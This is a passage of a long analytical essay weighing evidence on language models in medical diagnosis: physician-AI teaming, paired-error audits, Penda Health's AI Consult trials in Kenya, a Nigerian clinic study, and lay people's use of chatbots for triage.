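Their evidence that models outperform physicians is good for written cases. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. The strongest models of late 2026 do far better than that on common conditions with complete records, as Xia's results showed. But some of the comparisons exaggerate the models' advantage. The essay cites MAI-DxO as reaching the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians who had no colleagues, textbooks or internet. Compared with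 physicians who could look things up, it was right just over twice as often.

Emanuel and colleagues base their claim that adding a physician to a better model worsens the results mainly on the 2024 meta-analysis and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. HIFA's *Nature: Human-AI teaming in healthcare* gives the abstract of what appears to be the same review. Medical AI helped clinicians, but the team rarely did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, and teams did better when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first.

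The meta-analysis supports the essay's claim about averages. It gives weaker support to the idea that any human involvement does harm, because in more than 95% of the combinations the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Most hospitals would use a model this way, but there are other ways to combine the two. Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance, with the person and the AI doing separate parts of a task. Their combined result was slightly positive but very uncertain (g = 0.22, 95% CI −0.42 to 0.87). In the 2026 update, studies with some division of labour reported better results against both comparisons, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat that finding as exploratory because those studies may also have differed in other ways.

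Emanuel and colleagues offer two explanations for why doctors working with a better model would do worse than the model alone. One is that doctors lose skill as they come to depend on AI, which would reduce the number of cases where only the doctor is right. The other is algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. Medical Economics reports that about three-quarters of studies on the subject have found it, most strongly among highly trained experts. But the radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' study had a lower opinion of AI advice and still let it change their diagnoses. Even without algorithm aversion, the doctor in the worked example does worse than the better model if she is somewhat worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones than the new ratio requires.

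The essay also compares medicine to chess, where computers alone had overtaken the best teams of humans and computers by 2017. But in chess, the human and the computer both see the whole board. The doctor treating the man with flank pain can press on his abdomen or fetch the ultrasound machine, and she may find something the model was never given. A vignette removes this advantage by giving the doctor and the model the same facts.

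### Replies from physicians

Robert Wachter, a physician, predicts in his book that the best care will come from doctors aided by AI. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026) concedes that AI will often beat humans when somebody has already assembled the facts, and that doctors who intervene may sometimes hinder it. He also expects AI to learn to assemble the facts. His remaining objection is that doctors do many things besides choosing a diagnosis and a treatment, and that patients will continue to want them.

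In the same post, Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that AI doesn't need a doctor to collect the facts. Google's research system AMIE questioned actors playing patients in 159 simulated consultations. Physicians rated its questions about the patients' complaints favourably 97% of the time, compared with 50% for questions asked by physicians. Their best evidence is Zeltzer and colleagues' study of 461 real visits, in which an AI system chatted with each patient online and recommended treatment. Physicians then saw the patient and had access to the AI's recommendations, but their own recommendations were worse.

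This answers the complaint that every result comes from invented patients. But it does not show how the patients fared, and some physicians with access to the AI's recommendations may not have read them. Those cases would show how physicians perform alone rather than how they correct a model.

Ranji notes in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that hospitals working on quality improvement spent decades measuring whether staff carried out recommended steps, and learned that better scores did not always mean healthier patients. Ranji also cites a trial in Kenyan clinics, where a language model improved the written diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on treatment failure. The same objection applies to most of the evidence that doctors add something to a model, because it also consists of scores on written cases. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) similarly concludes,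 in a table of recent trials, that models can match or outperform clinicians on selected reasoning tasks, but that this does not establish that they are safe or effective in real care.

Emanuel and colleagues themselves raise the more specific problem of atypical patients. They note that a few studies since 2024 found that physicians alone did as well as or better than AI, including on cases with unusual features and on an intermittent form of atrial fibrillation. These cases make up C in the formula. A model can be better on average while doctors remain better on a recognisable group of patients. A hospital that could identify this group in advance would want doctors to decide those cases and leave the rest to the model, but nobody in this exchange shows how to identify the group reliably.

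The two main American physicians' organisations mostly argue for keeping doctors involved on grounds other than diagnostic accuracy. The American College of Physicians holds that AI "should be limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making", and the American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence" for the same reason. The association's chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians must stay in the loop because health care is delivered to people. He doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room, but patients' preferences do not show whether doctors, models or both together would miss fewer heart attacks.

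The AMA's later position is easier to test. Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, reports that the AMA's October framework for AI agents makes their clinical authority depend on evidence. On that view, a hospital could give a model more authority over one task, such as adjusting insulin doses, without giving it any over another.

Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, who both worked on Goh and colleagues' trial, accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. They still want clinicians to be responsible for treatment decisions, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), because somebody has to weigh a patient's circumstances, accept the risk and answer for the result. This position is compatible with much of what Emanuel and colleagues say about accuracy. A surgeon and a patient can accept a model's diagnosis of a small aneurysm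 and still decide together whether to operate. The two positions conflict when the person responsible for the decision also insists on overruling the diagnosis.

### A second reader has to fail on different cases

A doctor can catch a model's errors only in cases she gets right herself, whether or not the model is better on average. Amoei and colleagues use this point to argue for measuring shared errors. They write that many health systems assume a second automated check can only reduce error, as though the clinician and the model always failed on different cases.

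Doctors and models may err on different patients because some of their mistakes have different causes. Doctors make more mistakes when tired, and they give too much weight to diagnoses they have seen recently. Models invent facts and can change their answers when the same facts arrive in a different order. But their mistakes may also overlap, because models learn largely from text that people wrote and may pick up the habits of thought that mislead doctors. Petrova describes a study in which models showed human-like biases in medical recommendations, in many cases more strongly than practising doctors did. Even so, a bias they share can lead a doctor and a model to misjudge different patients.

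Some cases are also harder than others. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a computer program that different programmers had written independently, running each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee had explained in theory why even differently designed programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. In mammography, Amoei and colleagues find that lesions radiologists struggle to diagnose are also difficult for AI.

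Their worked example shows how to detect this. Suppose a hospital tests 1,000 cases with known answers and sorts them as follows.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 845 | 60 |
| **Clinician wrong** | 80 | 15 |

The clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71% of cases, or about 7 of the 1,000. Both are in fact wrong in 15 cases (1.5%, 95% CI 0.9% to 2.5%), 2.1 times as many.

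Even with twice the expected number of shared errors, the model would be right in 80 of the clinician's 95 errors, compared with 88 if the errors were independent. The clinician's ability to choose between the two answers matters much more here. With a RAIR and RSR of 0.6, she and the model would together make 71 errors (15 + 0.4 × 140). Removing the excess overlap would reduce that only to about 69, while raising both measures to 0.8 would reduce it to 43. Overlap becomes the larger worry if the 15 shared errors include most of the aneurysms, so Amoei and colleagues advise a separate, stricter limit for cases where a mistake could do serious harm.

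### Checking for overlap before buying

Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital run a paired-error audit before it adopts a model. Clinicians first record their diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer. The hospital then runs a fixed version of the model on the same information and scores both against a standard set in advance. It counts the cases where both were right, both were wrong, only the clinician was right, or only the model was right. The hospital then repeats the exercise with clinicians using the model, because the first round shows which errors the model could correct but not whether clinicians would accept the corrections. Overall accuracy is not enough to choose between models, because two models can each be 90% accurate while one is wrong on the same cases as the doctors and the other is right on those cases.

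The hospital also has to decide how much overlap it will accept. Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. The model in the table would fail, because even the lower end of its confidence interval is slightly above the limit of about 0.86% (1.2 times 0.71%). But good models would usually fail too. At these error rates, a doctor and a model with fully independent errors would pass only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000. Few hospitals have 20,000 cases for which experts have agreed on the right answer.

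A test based on the ratio can also reject a more accurate model. A model might be wrong in only 20 of the 1,000 cases, 10 of which the clinician also gets wrong. Chance predicts about two shared errors, so this model fails the test by a wide margin. Yet the clinician with a RAIR and RSR of 0.6 would make 48 errors with it, against 71 with the model in the table. As models improve, their remaining errors may be concentrated in the cases that everyone gets wrong, which would raise the ratio even as patients benefit. Amoei and colleagues separately require the model to be accurate enough, but a hospital that rejected every model that failed the ratio test could still turn down the better tool. They know of no hospital that has published the four counts for its own cases.

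### Mixed groups, and errors that build on each other

The best evidence that doctors and models make different errors comes from Zöller and colleagues' *Human-AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), which compared physicians and language models on the same 2,133 vignettes. Groups that combined physicians and models made the most accurate diagnoses. Amoei and colleagues report that, in this study, physicians' errors differed from models' errors more than one model's errors differed from another's.

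A hospital that wants to check a model's answers might therefore get more from a doctor than from a second model, even if the second model is more accurate than the doctor. If both models miss the same 10 cases in 100, the second corrects none of the first's errors. A doctor who misses 25 cases but gets six of those 10 right could correct those six, provided that whoever combines the answers gives hers enough weight on them. A group can combine answers by a fixed rule, such as counting votes, so that no single member has to decide when to believe the model. Zöller and colleagues' result is encouraging for that arrangement, but it is weaker evidence about how well a doctor does when she reads a model's answer before writing down her own.

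Once the doctor and the model interact, their judgments may no longer be independent. In 58 exchanges sampled from Everett and colleagues' trial, the model listed all of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered after the doctor and 3% when it answered first. This content steering leads the model to repeat errors it might otherwise have caught.

*Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026) describes a late-2026 paper in JAMA Internal Medicine, which argues that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up instead of cancelling out. That paper is probably the review by W. Michael Brode that Bihorac cites. Brode's review advises doctors to form an assessment before they consult AI and asks developers to build software that lets them do so.

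The claim that the doctor's and the model's errors simply add up is too strong for the average case. If it were true, doctors with a model would do worse than doctors without one, but the pooled trials found that they did better. The claim fits particular cases much better, such as that of the emergency doctor who suspected a kidney stone and had the model repeat her suspicion as if it were a second opinion. An audit that tested her and the model separately would not give the model her note, so it could record this as a case where the model would have corrected her mistake.

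## What happened when clinics used these tools

Penda Health, a private company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has used a language model with patients since February 2024. Researchers have evaluated its tool, AI Consult, three times, and in two of those evaluations they checked whether patients got better. Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, a non-physician with about three years of medical training who diagnoses and prescribes independently.

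### From the note to the alert and back

The second version of AI Consult, introduced in January 2025, runs in the background of the electronic record. When a clinical officer completes a field such as symptoms or diagnosis and moves on, the software sends the note to OpenAI's GPT-4o without identifying details. The accompanying instructions describe the clinic, summarise Kenyan guidelines and give examples of serious and minor problems. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

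A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert appears as a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can then leave the note as it is or revise it, and the model checks any revised note again.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a real case in which a clinical officer diagnosed acute bacterial tonsillitis. The patient's blood count showed anaemia with unusually small red cells, which the diagnosis did not mention. The model flagged the omission, listed iron deficiency as one possible cause of the anaemia and suggested considering iron tests. The revised note listed vomiting and iron deficiency anaemia as further diagnoses.

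The alert identified a real omission, but the clinical officer recorded a possible diagnosis suggested by the model as if it were established. The revised note contains no iron test. The note also still lists bacterial tonsillitis, although a test for streptococcus, the most common bacterial cause, was negative. The published part of the model's response does not flag that diagnosis as doubtful.

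### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

Between January and April 2025, Penda gave the second version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half, the model, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, ran without showing its output. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared the two groups over 39,849 visits (its counts for each group add up to 39,579). Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

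These percentages come from a much smaller random sample of 5,666 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the written records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Judging from the published figures, the physicians found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* praises the study but warns that such high error rates and an unusual way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than by chance.

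The physicians also judged only what the clinician had written. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Korom and colleagues are also concerned that clinicians whose notes a language model checks may learn to write what the model rates highly. When GPT-4.1 rated the visits in place of the physicians, the reduction in treatment errors was 21.5%.

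The tool had little effect until Penda persuaded its staff to use it. In the first month, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts, and the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were not statistically significant. Penda then made the tool faster, appointed colleagues as coaches and told clinicians how their handling of alerts compared with their peers'. Unresolved red alerts fell to 20% of visits among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among those without it. The headline reductions in errors come from this second period, so they reflect the combined effect of the tool and the coaching.

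OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians who rated the visits, took part in the analysis and advised Penda on developing the tool. Seven of the paper's 18 authors worked for OpenAI and ten for Penda. Because the raters did not know which group each visit came from, neither company could easily have influenced individual ratings, but both had an interest in the result.

Penda called patients eight days after their visits and reached about 39% of them. Of those reached, 3.8% in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the group without it said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Staff also filed 12 safety reports, and Penda's reviewers found none in which the model's advice had created a new risk.

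One patient in each group died, and in both cases the model had produced red alerts. One was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician could not see the alerts. The other was an infant with low blood oxygen, for whom the model had recommended oxygen. That visit was in the first weeks, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen, and Penda could not determine whether the clinician saw them.

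### Which advice clinicians took up

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) examined which recommendations clinicians followed, which the error rates do not show. Their paper, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, published in Nature Health in March, used records from July to September 2024, when Penda was using the first version of AI Consult. That version also ran on GPT-4o but gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button. For each of 1,469 visits, a physician compared the original note, the advice and the final note.

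The reviewers found invented or inaccurate content in 50 responses (3.4%). In one, the model misread "FGC", short for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. The reviewers judged 115 responses (7.8%) to contain actively harmful recommendations, most often an inappropriate drug. In 917 visits (62%), the clinician changed nothing in response to the advice. That figure alone does not show that clinicians relied too little on the advice, because 63% of the original notes raised no safety concern.

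| | Total | Taken up in the final note |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with harmful recommendations | 115 | 67 (58%): 25 fully, 42 partly |
| Original notes with a safety concern the advice could have fixed | 547 | 118 (22%): 67 fully fixed, 51 partly |

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on beneficial advice, but the two percentages measure different things. Beneficial advice counted as taken up only if the clinician changed the note in a way that reduced a risk, whereas harmful advice counted if the final note reflected it.

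In a later audit of the 37 most serious cases, most were omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. Clinicians who left their notes unchanged would count as accepting the advice in such cases, but as ignoring it when the model gave good advice. Reluctance to edit notes could therefore produce much of the gap between how often clinicians accepted harmful advice and how often they accepted good advice. In many of these cases, the clinician and the model may have made the same error, rather than the model leading the clinician to abandon a correct plan.

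Underreliance was also more common in absolute terms. In 362 visits, clinicians kept a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the model, compared with 67 visits in which harmful advice from the model reached the final note. Penda's follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

The review covered only visits where clinicians had asked for advice. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use of the button grew from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months in 2024. Clinicians often did not press it when a case looked familiar, so they got no second opinion when they were confident but wrong. This is one reason Penda made the second version run automatically. Clinicians gave a thumbs-up to 99.5% of the responses they rated, which suggests their ratings would have been a poor way to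 find the harmful ones.

### The randomised trial

The third evaluation was a trial of the second version, which ran on a May 2025 release of GPT-4o. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* in Nature Medicine in June 2026. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

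The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Physicians who did not know which group a patient belonged to decided which cases counted as failures. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). Yet after the analysis accounted for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (adjusted odds ratio 0.77). The 95% confidence interval, 0.55 to 1.08, includes 1, so the result is also consistent with no effect.

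The raw and adjusted figures can show opposite effects because the researchers randomised clinicians, not patients, and the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If clinics with higher failure rates had more of their patients in the tool group, the raw total would make the tool look worse than it was.

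| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 4 of 400 (1.0%) | 13 of 1,000 (1.3%) |
| Both clinics | 34 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 29 of 1,400 (2.1%) |

The tool group had a lower failure rate at each clinic but a higher one overall, because most of its patients were at the clinic where failure was more common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The trial's adjustment compares patients within the same clinic and allows for some clinicians having more failures than others.

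The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it is still imprecise. The trial recorded only 196 failures, fewer than two per clinician. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the 14 results are not independent. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Their results are compatible with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

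NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports an adjusted 23% decrease in treatment failures, which was not statistically significant. Before adjustment, the group with the tool had eight more failures than the group without it. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

The effect on the notes was much clearer. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and rated clinicians with the tool better on diagnoses, treatment plans and completeness of notes. The odds of a better rating were about 70% higher on each of the three measures. The software let clinicians copy the model's suggestions into the note, so the model may have written some of the better text.

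### What clinicians did with red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. It judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 somewhat or clearly unsafe. Clinicians followed 195 alerts fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases.

Most of the unjustified responses were underreliance. Even if clinicians had followed all 42 unsafe alerts and the panel had faulted them each time, 674 unjustified responses to safe or neutral alerts would remain. But clinicians rejected only 232 alerts outright, so at least 484 of the unjustified responses came from clinicians who had acted on some or all of the model's advice.

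Some of these clinicians may have had good reasons they did not write down. In Korom and colleagues' survey, one clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR that the recommendations are helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. A clinician who has seen many correct but unhelpful alerts could reasonably start to skim them and then miss part of an important one.

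The red alerts reveal little about overreliance because they cover only cases where the model flagged a problem. A clinician could also rely too much on a green tick. In the 2025 study, physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the model's last verdict on the diagnosis was green, and a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where its last verdict on treatment was green. These figures show how often green verdicts missed an error. They include clinicians who could not see the colours, so they don't show whether the tick discouraged anyone from checking. Testing that would require comparing how often clinicians corrected such errors with and without the tick on the screen.

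### A check against physicians and laboratory tests

Reviewers who only read a patient's record cannot know what the clinician failed to notice or write down. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having a physician also see every patient in their study. Their National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, reports on the study, which ran at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025.

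Community health workers with three years of training examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. A language model commented on each plan, and the health worker could revise it. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the patient independently, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which. The researchers also offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them.

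The health workers used the advice to change prescriptions for 54% of patients and diagnoses for 41%. After 95% of visits, they said it had helped them give better care. They reported an error by the model in only 0.5% of visits.

The physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered this by only 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Missing medicines became less common by 2.5 points, but tests that the physicians considered unhelpful rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

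The laboratory results were no more encouraging. After the advice, health workers ordered 27 more anaemia tests, one of which was positive. Of 49 patients whose blood showed anaemia, four had a test in their original plans and five in their revised plans. Health workers also ordered 30 fewer malaria tests, all but one of them unnecessary. The other was for a patient who had malaria. The model had advised making sure the test was positive before treating, but the health worker removed the test and kept the drug.

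Three academic physicians reviewed 59 of the patients using only the notes. The researchers had chosen these patients because the on-site physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a large change between the two versions. By the academics' ratings, the advice reduced the share of plans with an error by 15.8 percentage points. By the on-site physicians' ratings of the same patients, the reduction was 3.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

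The academics and the on-site physicians disagreed mainly about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the academics gave more credit for the extra care the model had recommended. The academics may have been better at judging long-term risk, or the on-site physicians, who had met the patients, may have doubted that the treatment would work for them. Either way, a study that relied only on reviewers of written notes would have reported a clear success.

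The health workers were poor at choosing among the model's recommendations. The model made about 3.8 per patient. The researchers used GPT-5 to classify them, and it rated 53% as bringing the plan closer to the physician's, 35% as taking it further away, and the rest as unclear. Health workers followed about 37% of the first kind and 34% of the second. If the first kind is treated as right advice and the second as wrong, the rough equivalents of RAIR and RSR are 0.37 and 0.66 (the share of the second kind they did not follow). These add up to 1.03, barely more than the 1 expected from someone who cannot tell good advice from bad.

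The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, since the physicians also ordered an anaemia test for only four of the 49 anaemic patients. The health workers knew that nobody would be treated according to their plans, which may have made them less careful.

### Why better notes may leave patients no better off

Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover regardless of what the clinician writes. Suppose a tool prevents 5.5 diagnostic errors per 100 visits, as the 2025 study implies, and one in 20 of those errors would have led to treatment failure within two weeks. The tool would then prevent about three failures per 1,000 patients, lowering the rate from 2.0% to 1.7%. That reduction would be worth 4 cents per patient, but a trial designed to detect a fall to 1% would probably miss it.

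These tools can also improve clinicians' notes without improving the care that follows. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians with the tool recorded 1,447 patients as at risk of diabetes but tested only 74 of them. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 132 patients, of whom 23 started treatment. The group without the tool did not do significantly better on either measure, and prescribing of antibiotics for fever was similar in the two groups. Even patients who get the right prescription may be unable to afford the drug or may stop taking it.

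The model also works only from what the clinician has entered. Njeri told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, whom she would have diagnosed with a cold and sent home. She got a yellow alert about his fast heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart. She listened, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The alert helped because someone had recorded the heart rate and because Njeri went back to the patient instead of just editing the note.

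To test how much missing information mattered, Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the physicians' descriptions of the patients instead of the health workers'. Its recommendations on laboratory tests moved closer to the physicians' decisions, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from those decisions. Poor notes therefore explain only part of the disappointing result.

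Some benefits take longer than two weeks to appear. Treating high blood pressure prevents strokes years later, and avoiding an unnecessary antibiotic mainly helps other people by slowing the spread of resistance. Short-term measures can make better care look worse. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judged their care by whether they got the medicine they expected.

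### What these clinics cannot show about hospitals elsewhere

The patients in the Kenyan trial were mostly young and mildly ill. Only 1.5% were over 55, and the researchers excluded anyone who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral. The man with flank pain would not have been in the trial. The trial recorded 27 hospitalisations and six deaths, with no significant difference between the groups, but these were too few events to rule out a rare but serious harm.

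The staff also differ from those of most hospitals in richer countries. If a specialist makes fewer mistakes than a clinical officer, the model has fewer to correct, and there are more correct diagnoses that its wrong advice could change. But a specialist may also be better at telling good advice from bad. The Kenyan and Nigerian results cannot show which of these effects would be larger. Penda was also not typical of clinic networks in Kenya, because it already had a reliable electronic record, regular audits and managers who coached staff to respond to alerts.

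All three Kenyan evaluations used GPT-4o, which current models far outperform on diagnosis. A newer model would probably give less harmful advice and miss fewer errors. But clinicians might not respond to it differently. Those in the trial fully followed only a fifth of the red alerts, although the panel considered more than nine in ten appropriate. In an emergency department, where more patients are in danger, each ignored warning or accepted mistake would do more harm on average. Serious outcomes would also be more common there, so a smaller trial could measure the effect on patients.

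## Patients who act on a chatbot's answer

In the Kenyan clinics, a clinical officer examined each patient and decided what to do with the model's advice. A patient who asks a chatbot at home has to do both alone. Suppose the man with flank pain, instead of going to the emergency department, tells a chatbot that his back hurts and asks whether he has strained a muscle. He leaves out his high blood pressure and the sudden start of the pain because he doesn't know they matter. He has no training to judge the reply and no ultrasound machine to check it, and if the chatbot recommends rest, he may follow that advice.

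A patient who consults a chatbot needs triage more than a diagnosis. Triage is a judgement of how soon a patient should get care and where. Undertriage means recommending less urgent care than the patient needs, and overtriage means recommending more urgent care than the patient needs.

SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (2026) found that 32% of American adults had turned to AI for health information. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of triage advice for patients, cites KFF's finding that 41% of these users said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. About 42% of those who asked about their physical health never followed up with a professional, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*. Some of them didn't need a doctor, so this figure doesn't measure missed care.

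In a June 2026 KFF poll, most people who used AI or social media said they were confident they could tell true information from false. The experiments by Shekar and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues give little support to that confidence, since wrong answers misled lay people in both.

### Chatbots alone and chatbots with people

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,298 British adults, published in Nature Medicine. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is constantly breathless and exhausted. Participants had to identify conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. A panel of doctors had set the right answers in advance.

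The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly Google. The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios directly. The results below come from Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) and heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*

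| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | 47% | about 43% |

People who used a chatbot identified a relevant condition significantly less often than the control group, and they were no better at choosing the level of care. The models themselves chose the right level of care in only about 56% of cases, so even a participant who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would have been right no more often than that.

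According to heise online, Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, considers the high scores for models alone somewhat misleading, because people with expertise probably wrote the queries. Her criticism of the first row is fair, but it does not affect the comparison between the other two. A more serious limitation is that the participants were not ill. Someone who has only read about a pain cannot feel where it hurts when a chatbot asks, and has less reason to keep asking questions.

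The trial also casts doubt on tests that replace the patient with software. In *Bot-ched advice*, Blackburn (2025) reports that the chatbots did much better when another chatbot played the patient than when a person did. Many studies of how well models question patients, including the simulated consultations by Fang and colleagues, use software as the patient.

### Information lost in both directions

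The model mentioned at least one relevant condition in 65% to 73% of the conversations, compared with 94.9% of the time when it was given the full scenario, a drop of 22 to 30 percentage points. The rate was at least another 30 points lower in participants' final answers.

Participants caused much of the first loss by leaving out details. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a conversation in which a participant mentioned severe stomach pains lasting an hour, but not where they were or how often they came. The model suggested indigestion. The missing details would probably have pointed to gallstones.

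The second loss happened after the model had given the right answer. Its replies often mixed good and bad suggestions, and participants struggled to tell them apart. Blackburn reports that the right diagnosis often came up during the chat but that participants no longer considered it a real possibility by the end.

Two participants with the same headache scenario got opposite advice from GPT-4o. One wrote that the headache was the worst ever and had come on suddenly, and the model told this person to go to an emergency room. The other described a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down, and light that hurt the eyes. GPT-4o said this could be a migraine or tension headache and suggested rest in a dark room. The second participant did not mention the sudden onset, an important sign of bleeding around the brain. But a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also be signs of meningitis,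 so the model still had enough information to recommend urgent care.

Most of these failures were not overreliance. The participant with stomach pains gave the model too little information, and participants who dropped a correct diagnosis relied on it too little. The participant whom GPT-4o told to rest would have overrelied by accepting that advice, because they could have checked it by calling a doctor. The control group's higher score for identifying conditions suggests that some people would have done better with a search engine, and trusting the chatbot instead is also overreliance. The trial's results do not include what each participant would have answered before the chat, so they cannot show how common each failure was.

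### Chatbots that ask the questions

Andrew Bean told The New York Times that users should not have to write the perfect question, and that chatbots should gather information the way doctors do. OpenAI replied that it had phased out the model used in the trial, and that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested this remedy on people with real symptoms. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app talked to one of five chatbots, assigned at random and built on the company's Gemini model. One chatbot let the user lead the conversation. Two asked the questions that medical students learn to ask, such as when a symptom began and what makes it worse, and the other two chose their own questions.

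Breda and colleagues compared each chatbot's list of five possible diagnoses with the diagnosis participants said a doctor had given them. The four chatbots that interviewed the user were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. Lists included the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time when the chatbots asked standard questions and 72.1% of the time when they asked their own, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors who read the same conversations were less accurate than the chatbots, but they could not ask the users questions.

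Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and the researchers had to rely on those reports. Google also ran the study on its own product. The study is still good evidence that a chatbot can recover much of what users fail to mention. It is weaker evidence about the second loss in Bean and colleagues' trial, because Breda and colleagues graded the chatbot's list, not what users believed or did after reading it.

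### Three published cases

In August 2025, Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases published a report on a 60-year-old man who had poisoned himself with bromide. After reading about the harms of table salt and consulting ChatGPT, he replaced salt for three months with sodium bromide he had bought online. He arrived at an emergency department with hallucinations. 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT* adds that he claimed his neighbour was poisoning him. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the healthy range, and he spent three weeks in hospital.

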